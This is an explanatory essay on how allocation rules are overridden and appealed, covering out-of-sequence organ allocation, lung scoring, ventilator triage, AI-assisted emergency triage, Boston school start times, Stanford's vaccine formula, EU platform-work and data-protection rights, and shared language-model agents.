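A procurement organisation can depart from the ranking much further. In *allocation out of sequence*, it stops working down the list and offers the organ to a program it expects to accept. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this program can then give a kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank. The skipped programs may never learn that the kidney was available.

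This kind of override lets one hospital choose who benefits, whereas the booking desk's overrides move a scanner hour to a particular patient. The organisation enters a code for the patients it bypasses, but the code can be as vague as "Other, specify."

Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, put the share of organs allocated out of sequence at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. Wilkerson chairs the group that the network set up to deal with the practice.

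### Two kidneys from the same donor

Skipping patients is easiest to defend when a kidney is so poor that most surgeons would refuse it. Yu and colleagues tested that defense by looking at donors who had one kidney given in the proper order and the other out of sequence. A donor's two kidneys are the same age and have been through the same illnesses, so they should usually have been about equally good.

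Out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Split pairs grew fastest, from 97 across 15 procurement organisations in 2020 to 1,698 across all 56 operating in 2024.

Organisations also left the list much sooner. In split pairs, the median position at which they first did so fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. Each position is one patient, and one hospital may have dozens of patients near the top. The number of hospitals that received an offer before that point fell less steeply, from 14 to 10.

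The two kidneys went to noticeably different groups of people.

| Recipients in split pairs, 2020–2024 | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
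| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |

These figures don't show that anyone chose patients by race or insurance. The match run gives patients credit for waiting time, so it favors people who have spent years on dialysis. A hospital that is free to choose may prefer a healthier patient who can come in tonight, and such patients more often have good insurance. Either way, the people who had waited longest were passed over.

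Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two groups of recipients. After they adjusted for age, race, diabetes and several other factors, the death rate was 16% lower in the out-of-sequence group, with a plausible range from 30% lower to 2% higher. They did not adjust for time on dialysis, which was shorter in that group, so the comparison may make the out-of-sequence transplants look better than they were. It also leaves out the patients whom the organisations skipped.

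Only one in seven second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, although that was the obvious choice if the aim was to place kidneys quickly. The out-of-sequence kidneys traveled further, a median of 164 nautical miles instead of 122, and spent 24 hours in cold storage instead of 19.

There are some innocent explanations. A hospital that has taken one risky kidney may not want to double the risk. National data don't record damage to a single kidney, and 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which are more awkward to transplant because they have a shorter vein. The extra hours in storage may also be a reason for skipping rather than a result of it. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for a 17-fold rise in four years.

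### Would the kidneys have gone to waste?

Procurement organisations say they bypass the ranking to save organs. A kidney deteriorates in storage, and refusals take time. If 20 programs in a row took all the time they are allowed before refusing, the offers would take ten and a half hours. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) accept that a strict order protects fairness but argue that it can become inefficient when time is short.

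Federal regulators also judge these organisations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted, and can remove organisations that perform badly. Their trade association, AOPO, objects that its members cannot control which organs hospitals accept, and says regulators are pushing them to recover organs from more medically complex donors. By its count, its members recovered 11,342 organs in one year that no transplant center accepted.

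Results at a single hospital can look better than the national ones. Parajuli and colleagues studied 498 kidney recipients at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of whom received out-of-sequence kidneys. Those 89 were older and had waited an average of 996 days, compared with 1,399 for the others, but the two groups did not differ by race or sex. Survival over four years was similar, though 89 patients are too few to rule out a large difference. Their death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% lower to 94% higher than that of the other recipients.

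OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* reports that organ non-use rose as skipping became more common, the opposite of what we would expect if skipping saved organs. But organisations were also recovering more difficult organs over the same period, so waste might have risen even faster without skipping.

Skipping has fallen more recently. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year to October 2024 with the year after. Out-of-sequence kidney transplants fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons used rose from 69.7% to 72.0%.

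| Kidney risk score (lower is better) | Share used, before and after | Share of transplants out of sequence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 96.9% → 96.8% | 8.0% → 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 92.7% → 94.8% | 13.5% → 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 73.9% → 76.1% | 24.8% → 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% → 33.4% | 29.6% → 30.7% |

Skipping fell for the better kidneys with no visible increase in waste. Hospitals use about 97% of the best kidneys, so the argument that skipping prevents waste was never strong for those. Skipping did not fall for the worst kidneys, of which hospitals throw away two in three, so these figures can't show how less skipping would affect waste among them.

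The comparison has other weaknesses. Between the two years, the network changed how it calculates the risk score, which moved some kidneys from one row to another. The government had also begun to press organisations to follow the list. A trial would give a clearer answer if it randomly assigned hard-to-place kidneys to the ordinary order or a faster method, much as the car parts retailer did with its buyers' overrides.

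### Counting the skips

Procurement organisations probably never had the right to skip the list this way. The health department reads the federal rules as allowing a transplant hospital, but not a procurement organisation, to redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste. By that reading, procurement organisations were making thousands of overrides a year without the authority to do so.

On 10 July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered it to set up a working group on the problem. The network also adopted a shared definition, which counts an allocation as out of sequence if an offer, acceptance or transplant departs from the match run in a way the network's policy doesn't allow. Analysts identify these cases by five bypass codes.

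HRSA then launched a public dashboard, which its *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents as a way for patients, doctors and researchers to help spot patterns. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, the dashboard showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence in June 2025, compared with 19% for 2024.

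Each procurement organisation also gets a monthly compliance report. HRSA keeps these reports private because small numbers could identify patients, but its *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, generated in January 2026, shows the format with an invented organisation. One table compares each hospital's share of the organisation's out-of-sequence organs with its share of all the organisation's organs. In the sample, one hospital gets 6.4% of the out-of-sequence organs and 2.7% of all organs, a gap that might lead an auditor to ask about favoritism.

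The sample report also gives medians for all 55 real organisations. In the year to November 2025, the median organisation placed 15.5% of its organs out of sequence. The medians by organ were 18.5% for kidneys, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts. The 15.5% figure also suggests a decline from 19% in 2024, though the two can't be compared exactly because the first is a median across organisations and the second is a national share.

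All these figures depend on honest record-keeping. In December 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to the network's president about a practice called an "open offer," in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to a backup patient instead. The procurement organisation typically then changes the recorded acceptance for the first patient to a refusal.

If staff record a skip as a refusal, the record shows that the first patient's program refused an organ it had accepted, and omits the hospital's decision to give it to somebody else. HRSA also found responses that were changed from "yes" or "no" to "bypass." The final data keep only the latest response. Yu and colleagues warn that open offers may have led them to undercount out-of-sequence transplants, and the same problem could affect the recent decline. If staff recorded more skips as refusals, the official rate would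 fall even though no fewer patients were skipped.

The working group has proposed that a valid offer must go through the network's computer system, name the donor and patient, and carry a time stamp. It also wants routine audits and a standard fast route for kidneys that are hard to place. According to OPTN (2026), the board discussed letting several hospitals consider such a kidney at once, with the kidney still going to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. If 20 hospitals had the same hour to reply, the answers would arrive in one hour instead of ten and a half. This would remove much of the reason for skipping patients, although board members raised concerns about distance and doctors' discretion.

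The government wants stronger powers too. HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) describes a planned regulation that would let the health secretary enforce certain allocation policies directly for the first time.

### Changing the lung score to reduce skipping

For lungs, the network changed the ranking itself. Until 2023, it sorted patients into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles of the donor, and ranked them within each group. Since then, it has ranked them by a *composite allocation score* of up to 100 points. OPTN (2021) proposed the score to reduce deaths on the waiting list and make a patient's chances depend less on where she lives.

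The network asked patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the goals of lung allocation two at a time. Its lung committee used their answers and simulations to decide how much weight to give each factor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

| Factor | Original maximum | Maximum since May 2026 |
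|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when she joined the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |
| Hard-to-match blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Immune system that rejects many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Hard-to-match height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Has donated an organ herself | 5 | 4.72 |

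For most factors, the system first converts a patient's details into a rating between 0 and 100%, then multiplies it by the weight. OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the formula for urgency, where *W* is the number of days out of the next 365 that the patient can expect to live without a transplant:

rating = (25^(1 − *W*/365) − 1) / 24

The curve is much steeper for the sickest patients. A patient whose expected survival falls from 60 days to 30 gains 4.4 points, but one who falls from 330 days to 300 gains only 0.4. This is because, according to the guide, very urgent patients may not live long enough to get another offer. Some of the other weights have little to do with medicine. A past donor gets 4.72 points for having donated to somebody else, and being under 18 adds slightly more points than having a month to live.

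In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, six versions of the score cut deaths on the lung waiting list by 36% to 47%, with larger drops when distance counted for less. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that more patients received transplants and fewer died waiting after the change took effect. But lungs traveled further, and skipping increased.

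In October 2025, HRSA linked the increase in skipping to the new score. On 20 November the network's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and reduce the others in proportion, which was an emergency action according to OPTN (2025). The change was meant to make the ranking easier to follow by shortening trips and putting fewer hospitals near the top of each list.

The change had a larger effect than the move from 10 points to 15 suggests, because the board also replaced the formulas that turn distance into points. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points. Suppose two patients are alike except that the more distant one can expect to live 60 days without a transplant and the nearer one 120.

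| Points for urgency and distance | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days to live, 1,000 miles away | 14.3 + 7.2 = 21.5 | 13.5 + 3.8 = 17.3 |
| 120 days to live, 400 miles away | 8.0 + 8.4 = 16.4 | 7.6 + 12.8 = 20.3 |

The sicker patient led by 5 points under the old score and trails by 3 under the new one. Someone who looked only at the weights would miss most of this change.

Many lung patients and specialists objected. Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), writing with 17 other patient groups, said the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. Its letter cites modeling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among hard-to-match patients, who can accept so few donors that they may need lungs from far away. The foundation also argued that skipping in lung allocation had "largely resolved itself."

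The board took public comments only after the change. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the page that collected them until 3 July 2026, acknowledges that the new score "will not completely alleviate" skipping. One commenter, the director of a laboratory that matches donors and patients, said they saw no modeling for patients with highly sensitized immune systems. A Florida organ procurement organisation accepted the board's right to decide but wanted it to explain why it had rejected its experts' advice.

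The board has a reasonable argument, because a ranking that puts the sickest patients first doesn't help them if operators ignore it. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* that when lists were skipped, medically complex lungs tended to go to less urgent patients. A less ambitious ranking that everyone followed could therefore serve urgent patients better than one that people often skipped.

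But the same finding suggests that the quality of the lungs partly explains the skipping, and shorter trips won't improve their quality. The case for acting without consultation is even weaker, because the emergency change did not take effect until 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, which left enough time to ask for comments and run the missing simulations. The change expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent or replaces it.

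### Why the treating doctor doesn't allocate ventilators

Transplant officials can study an override months later, but in a severe epidemic a hospital might have to choose between two patients who both need its last ventilator within the hour. Many American crisis plans give that choice to a *triage officer*, a senior doctor who is treating neither patient. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines do this, as does a model policy that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020.

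A treating doctor owes loyalty to her own patient. If she also had to ration ventilators, she would have to argue for him and judge him at the same time, and he might reasonably stop trusting her. She also knows little about the patients on other wards. A triage officer can compare all the patients by the same standard, and the treating doctor doesn't have to refuse her own patient.

The plans divide authority much as the scanner hospital did. Treating doctors report test results, the triage officer applies a scoring rule based mainly on the chance of survival, and the state or hospital decides beforehand what the rule should count. Under New York's guidelines, the officer reviews each ventilator patient after 48 hours and again after 120, and can give the ventilator to someone else if the patient isn't improving enough.

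A drawback of this separation is that the triage officer may never see the patient. A doctor at the bedside might notice that the patient is recovering faster than his blood tests suggest. The officer loses useful information if she ignores such impressions, but doctors have a reason to exaggerate them if she accepts them. The plans mostly have her ignore them to avoid that exaggeration.

### Appeals when a ventilator is at stake

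An appeal against a triage decision also has to be quick, and it affects a patient who isn't part of it. Suppose two patients need one ventilator, and lower scores come first. Mr. Adams scores 3 and Mr. Brown scores 4, so the ventilator goes to Mr. Adams. Mr. Brown's family points out that the hospital used another man's kidney test, and the corrected score is 2. The ventilator should now go to Mr. Brown, but Mr. Adams may die as a result, and his family may not know that anyone has appealed.

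The Pittsburgh policy therefore limits appeals against a first decision to errors in calculating the score. It allows a fuller appeal when the triage officer wants to take a ventilator away from a patient already using it. A committee of at least three people, independent of both the officer and the treating team, decides the fuller appeal by majority vote. A family cannot win an appeal by objecting to the policy as a whole.

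New York's guidelines combine two kinds of review. Families can appeal immediately over procedural mistakes, such as a decision that ignored one of the required medical criteria. A committee also reviews groups of past decisions to see whether officers are applying the rules consistently. This lets the committee find patterns that no single family could see, though too late to help patients who have already died.

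Narrow appeals are sensible during an emergency, because reopening the whole policy for each family would leave ventilators unused in the meantime. But they don't protect patients from a bad rule. If a score treats a stable disability as a sign that someone is likely to die, it can be calculated correctly and still be unfair. Pennsylvania revised its plan in April 2020 after disability groups complained to federal civil rights officials. The groups had to challenge the rule itself, and it helped that they did so before hospitals needed to use it.

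### When nurses overrule AI triage

Emergency departments rank patients by urgency. A nurse usually assigns each arrival to one of five levels. In some hospitals, a machine-learning model now recommends a level to the nurse. The model uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and medical history to estimate how likely she is to need intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It learns to make these estimates from data on earlier patients, whereas the match run applies rules that a board wrote. The nurse can accept the recommended level or change it.

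A triage nurse sometimes has good reasons to change the ranking. She can see that a patient is gray and sweating, or hear that his pain began while he was lifting a sofa. But if a doctor sees one patient every 15 minutes, moving him ahead of six others makes each of them wait 15 minutes longer, or an hour and a half in total. Nobody in the waiting room knows why he was moved up.

The rate at which nurses override a model is a poor measure of how often they disagree with it. Suppose a nurse, judging alone, would choose a different level from the model for 20 patients in every 100. If she sees the model's recommendation first and accepts it in 15 of those cases, the records will show an override rate of 5%. The hospital might conclude that she agrees with the model about 95% of patients, when she has deferred to it in three quarters of the cases where her own judgment differed. The hospital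 can measure how often they disagree by having her enter her own level before she sees the recommendation, which takes a few seconds per patient.

It is also hard to tell whether the overrides were right. If a nurse moves a patient up and a doctor treats him quickly enough to keep him out of intensive care, the record will look as if he was never very ill. A model later trained on that record would count her good decision as a mistake and rank the next patient like him lower. A fair review of her decision has to consider what she knew when the patient arrived, as well as what happened to him afterwards.

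## How can people who lose out dispute a decision?

An appeal over a shared resource is harder to settle than an appeal against a parking fine. A driver who wins her appeal gets her money back, and no other driver loses anything. When a resource is shared, as with the two patients who needed the same ventilator, the winner's gain comes out of somebody else's share, and that person may not know about the appeal.

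In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission had to hear two competing applicants before choosing between them. Two companies in Michigan had applied for the same radio frequency. The commission gave one of them a licence without a hearing and offered the other a hearing afterwards. The court held that this later hearing gave the second company little chance, because the frequency had already been assigned.

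Before it rules on an appeal, a hospital could follow the same principle by contacting the patient who would lose her slot if the appeal succeeded. This is practical when one other patient is affected and there is a day to spare, but much less practical when the appeal could displace any of ten people.

### Four remedies for one lost hour

Suppose the board's rule produces its usual timetable of four hours for emergency, six for cancer and none for orthopaedics. Ms. Clark, an orthopaedic patient, appeals. The software valued her scan at 3 because her file left out signs of a bone infection. With the correct value of 8, she would have had an hour and cancer would have had five. The hospital has at least four ways to respond.

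| Remedy | Emergency, cancer, orthopaedics | Benefit that day | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the allocation | 4, 5, 1 | 74 | A cancer patient who had a slot |
| Use a reserved hour | 4, 5, 1 | 74 | A cancer patient who never had a slot |
| Compensate her later | 4, 6, 0 | 72 | A later patient, or the budget |
| Change only future decisions | 4, 6, 0 | 72 | Ms. Clark |

*Re-running the allocation* gives the result the rule should have produced, but the cancer patient who loses her slot may already have taken a day off work and arranged a lift. If this disruption to her lowers the total by another 3, to 71, the hospital would have done better to leave the timetable alone. A full re-run may also change everyone else's appointment time. The software should therefore look for the corrected timetable that moves the fewest people.

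*Holding a reserve* avoids breaking a promise, because the board allocates only nine hours each day and keeps one back, but an unused hour wastes a benefit of 6. If the desk could never fill that hour, the reserve would do more good than refusing every appeal only if appeals succeeded on more than three days in four. If the desk can offer the hour to a waiting cancer patient once the deadline for appeals has passed, no benefit is lost on days without a successful appeal. The reserve is then the most attractive of the four options where appeals are common, although it can't provide an hour for a second successful appellant on the same day, and departments that know about a spare hour have a reason to appeal for it.

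*Compensation* leaves tomorrow's timetable as it is and gives Ms. Clark something else, such as a slot the day after. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit of her scan from 8 to 5 because the infection does some damage in the meantime. Under the board's rule, she would now rank below the cancer patients and be turned away again, so the hospital would have to guarantee her the slot. Someone who wasn't on the list when the software made its mistake would then lose an hour. The hospital could instead pay a private clinic to scan Ms. Clark tomorrow, which would cost it money but wouldn't take an hour from another patient.

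*Changing only future decisions* might mean that staff check every file the evening before. This doesn't help Ms. Clark. But if the same mistake happens once a week, preventing it gains 2 each time, or 104 a year, while correcting her case gains only 2. The hospital can combine this with any of the other remedies, and usually should.

### Wrong facts and wrong rules

Ms. Clark accepts the board's rule but disputes the figure the software used when applying it. The head of orthopaedics objects to the rule itself because she wants waiting time to count. One way to tell these complaints apart is to ask whether each would still stand if the software had every fact right and applied the rule perfectly. Ms. Clark would then have no complaint, but the head of orthopaedics would still want the rule changed.

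The booking desk or an independent reviewer can settle a complaint about facts in an hour. A complaint about the rule should go to the board, because it reopens the choice of weights for every patient. If a reviewer gives one orthopaedic patient an hour because he thinks long waits should count, he has changed the rule for her alone, and patients who have waited just as long but didn't appeal get nothing.

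Reviewers still need a way to pass on what they learn. If 30 of the 40 appeals in a month come from patients with out-of-date files, the board has a problem that no single ruling will fix.

### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools carry many pupils by bus, and the district saves money when each bus serves several schools in a morning. Suppose the district has 300 bus trips to make. If every school started at 8:30, the district would need 300 buses, but with three start times an hour apart it might need only 100. Schools therefore share a limited supply of convenient start times, and a school that moves to a better time may need buses that another school is using.

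In 2016 Boston's school district launched a national competition to improve its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the team wrote with school officials, describes how the program assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to them. The program searches for the best way to meet goals that people set, and doesn't learn those goals from data. In the summer of 2017 the district used it to cut its fleet by 7%. The MIT researchers estimated that running 50 fewer buses saved about $5 million a year.

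The district then applied the software to start times. Officials wanted high schools to start after 8:00, because teenagers tend to fall asleep late, and elementary schools to finish before 4:00. They also wanted to choose times that suited pupils with special needs, and to save more on transport so they could spend the money in classrooms. Under the new timetable, the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

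The city's School Committee approved the policy unanimously in early December 2017, and the district published the new times. About 85% of schools would have had a new start time. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, when many parents were still at work. Angry parents packed a public meeting, and on 22 December the district withdrew the plan.

K-12 Dive quotes Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, on the reaction: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He has a point, but the parents also had one, because the officials' goals covered when each school would start and not how far that time would move from the timetable families had arranged their jobs around. A mother who would have had to give up her job was pointing out a real cost that the plan did not properly account for. She objected to the rule,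 so changing only her child's school's start time would not have answered her objection.

The withdrawal also meant that about two thirds of high school pupils lost a planned move to a start after 8:00. Because the protest was mostly about the younger children and the district dropped the whole plan at once, nobody had to decide in public whether a later start for a 16-year-old was worth an earlier one for a seven-year-old.

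Officials had narrower options, such as waiting a year or limiting how far any school's start time could move. They could also have used the software to estimate what each exception would cost. If keeping one elementary school at its old time had required five extra buses, the exception would have cost about $500,000 a year, and people could have argued about whether it was worth the money.

The bus routes caused no comparable protest. K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team kept working with the district to make transport more efficient. Families probably accepted the routes because a slightly longer walk to the stop is a small loss, while a start time two hours earlier can disrupt their whole day.

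### Stanford's vaccine ranking

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff should get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. In ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), a resident complains that residents had to put breathing tubes into patients, while some senior doctors had been talking to the residents by video call.

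STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes the formula as rules-based and says it took account of age, job and public health guidance. Many people called it an algorithm, which made it sound like a learned model. A chief resident told colleagues that two features of the formula hurt them. It used where a person worked, but residents rotate between departments and had no fixed location to enter. It also gave priority to age, and most residents are young.

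The epidemiologist Whitney Robinson, quoted in Government Technology, explained why the second feature was a mistake. Ranking by age makes sense for the general public because older people are more likely to die of Covid. But Stanford applied it to a group that was getting early doses because of exposure to the virus, so a 68-year-old executive working from home could rank ahead of a 29-year-old working in the emergency department.

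A made-up score shows how the two problems differ. It gives one point per year of age and up to 40 points for infections in a person's department.

| Person | Age | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 68, working from home | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Emergency resident, 29, no department recorded | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| The same resident, department recorded | 29 | 40 | 69 |

The missing department is an error of fact, and the resident could win an appeal about it. But she would still rank below the radiologist unless the formula itself changed, because it gives age so much weight.

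The residents objected publicly. They sent a letter on 17 December, according to The Verge's *Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers* (2020). Michigan Public (2020) quotes them as understanding that someone had identified the error on the Tuesday, and that a decision was then made not to revise the list before its release. If so, the hospital had time to re-run the allocation before anybody had lost a promised dose, when doing so would have been easiest. Counting the people in each job on the list would have revealed the problem without any appeal.

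About 100 residents and fellows protested the next day. BigDATAwire (2020) reports that Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." But people had chosen the formula's inputs and weights, so whoever approved them was at fault. The heads of the hospital and the medical school apologised to staff by email that day. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that Stanford dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. One resident told the paper that program directors and department chairs had no part in the original decisions either. Any of them could have told the designers that residents have no fixed department.

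Stanford could not take back doses that staff had already received, so it reallocated the rest. This remedy was fairly gentle because more vaccine was coming, and anyone the residents displaced would probably wait days or weeks. A hospital that had given its last ventilator to the wrong patient could not correct the mistake this way.

### Rights under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, some legal rights to challenge automated decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million. The directive requires humans to make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. Workers can also ask for reasons and contest the result.

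The directive provides for three of the four remedies the hospital considered. A platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If its decision violated the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, such as changing the software.

These rights do much more for a worker who complains than for one who would lose out if the complaint succeeded. Suppose a scheduling program gives Friday evening's shift to one courier, and another shows that it misread her availability. The platform could correct the mistake by taking the shift from the first courier, and the directive doesn't require it to hear from him beforehand. He could then ask for a review himself, but the shift might be over before he got an answer. Platforms also have a separate duty to evaluate how their automated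 systems affect workers, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. This protects him better because the evaluation can consider both couriers, although it would come too late to change who worked that Friday.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). In the other 23 countries, a courier generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private platform until it is written into national law. The European Commission has urged those governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’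 status with sweeping new directive*).

### Article 22 and the people an appeal displaces

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. The article covers fixed formulas as well as systems that learn.

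A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human merely clicks "approve". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that a human had meaningfully intervened. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

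But Article 22 can protect one side of an allocation dispute and not the other. If the scanner software turned Ms. Clark away by itself, she might have a right to human review. If a review panel then gave her a cancer patient's hour on the scanner, the cancer patient would have no claim under the article, because humans would have made that second decision.

People who want to appeal also need evidence. Turki reports that drivers made Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, disclose how some of their systems worked. The drivers used their GDPR right to see their personal data. That right generally covers only data about the person who asks, so a driver can learn his own rating but not whether the driver who got the airport trip had a lower one. To show that a platform did not follow its own ranking, he may need a regulator or a court to look at both drivers' records.

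The Commission has proposed loosening these rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, a company could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Turki adds that employers would have more grounds to refuse a request for data, for example if a worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute.

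An early compromise draft among EU member states dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that three-way negotiations over the law come next. The present Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations end in a new law.

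### What human oversight adds

Legislators have postponed some duties in the EU AI Act, including those in Article 14 on human oversight. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment and education, according to The National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

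Even when it applies, Article 14 will not give anyone a right of appeal. A patient can ask the booking desk to override the software, but the article doesn't require the desk to answer her or to consult the patient who would lose the hour. Another article entitles people to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. This would help them prepare an appeal, but the article doesn't provide anyone to hear it.

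The Act would probably not have covered either of the American cases had they happened in Europe. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as Stanford's formula did. Its education category covers matters such as admissions and grading, but not school start times. European parents in the same position as those in Boston would have had to rely on ordinary public law and local politics, much as the Boston parents did.

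### How often do workers appeal and win?

Few good figures exist on how often workers appeal against automated schedules, or how often they succeed. The best-documented disputes concern closed accounts, as in the Uber case. Three successes out of four in court are a poor guide to the usual rate, because people rarely go to court with a weak case. Closed accounts are also easier to put right than lost shifts, because Uber can reopen a driver's account without closing another, whereas giving a courier back a Friday evening shift means taking it from someone else.

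Appeals can have a high success rate even in a system that corrects very few of its mistakes. The research group KFF found that in 2023, Americans with health insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Some of the denials that nobody appealed must have been wrong too. A platform that reported only the success rate of appeals would leave out everyone who was too busy or too afraid of losing work to complain. It would also need to publish the number of decisions and appeals, and to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

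For shifts, speed matters as much as the chance of winning. A courier who appeals on Thursday about Friday's shift gains little from a reply two weeks later. By then the platform can only compensate her or give her a later shift that another courier might have had. Compensation works better here than it did for Ms. Clark, because the courier mostly lost money. If she would have earned €60 on Friday but took a Monday shift for €35 instead, the platform can pay her the €25 difference, and the courier who worked on Friday keeps his wages.

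## Can language-model agents serve several people at once?

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a model such as ChatGPT or Claude reads messages, plans what to do, and acts through tools like email, calendars and databases. It accepts whatever people type, whereas a transplant list or a runway schedule accepts claims in a fixed form, such as a blood test or an arrival time. Teams now share such agents, and when two colleagues want different things, the agent may have only their messages as evidence of who is asking and what they are entitled to.

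### Trained for one user

Language models learn to hold a conversation from examples that nearly always include only one user. Each example has separate places for background instructions, the user's words and the model's reply. Some companies have added a place for software developers, but as Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), this still doesn't separate one user from another.

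Companies then train the model toward a single reward. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns from their choices to give each reply a score *r*:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney survey in different notation. If 60 raters in 100 prefer reply A, its score is about 0.41 above B's, and training pushes the model toward replies like A for everybody. The score doesn't show who the other 40 raters were, or whether they disliked A a little or a lot. This does limited harm in a private chat, because a user who dislikes a reply can ask for another, but in a shared calendar one reply sets the schedule for everyone.

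When three department heads write to a shared scheduling agent, the software around the model usually pastes their messages into one block and presents it as coming from a single user. A label before each message names the sender, but it is just more text, like a sentence in which somebody claims to be in charge. Yang and colleagues tried three label styles, from a plain "says" after the name to formal tags, and found that style mattered much less than the choice of model. They suggest that future formats instead record each person's verified identity, their authority and what they may see.

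### Weights and hard limits

Yang and colleagues describe the task of a shared agent as choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σ *wᵢ* · *Uᵢ*(*a*)

from among the actions that a written policy allows. *Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves person *i*, given her private information and her role, and *wᵢ* is a weight that somebody else has set. The policy imposes two hard limits. The agent may not satisfy a lower-ranking person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone higher, and it may not reveal private information to anyone whom the policy doesn't authorise.

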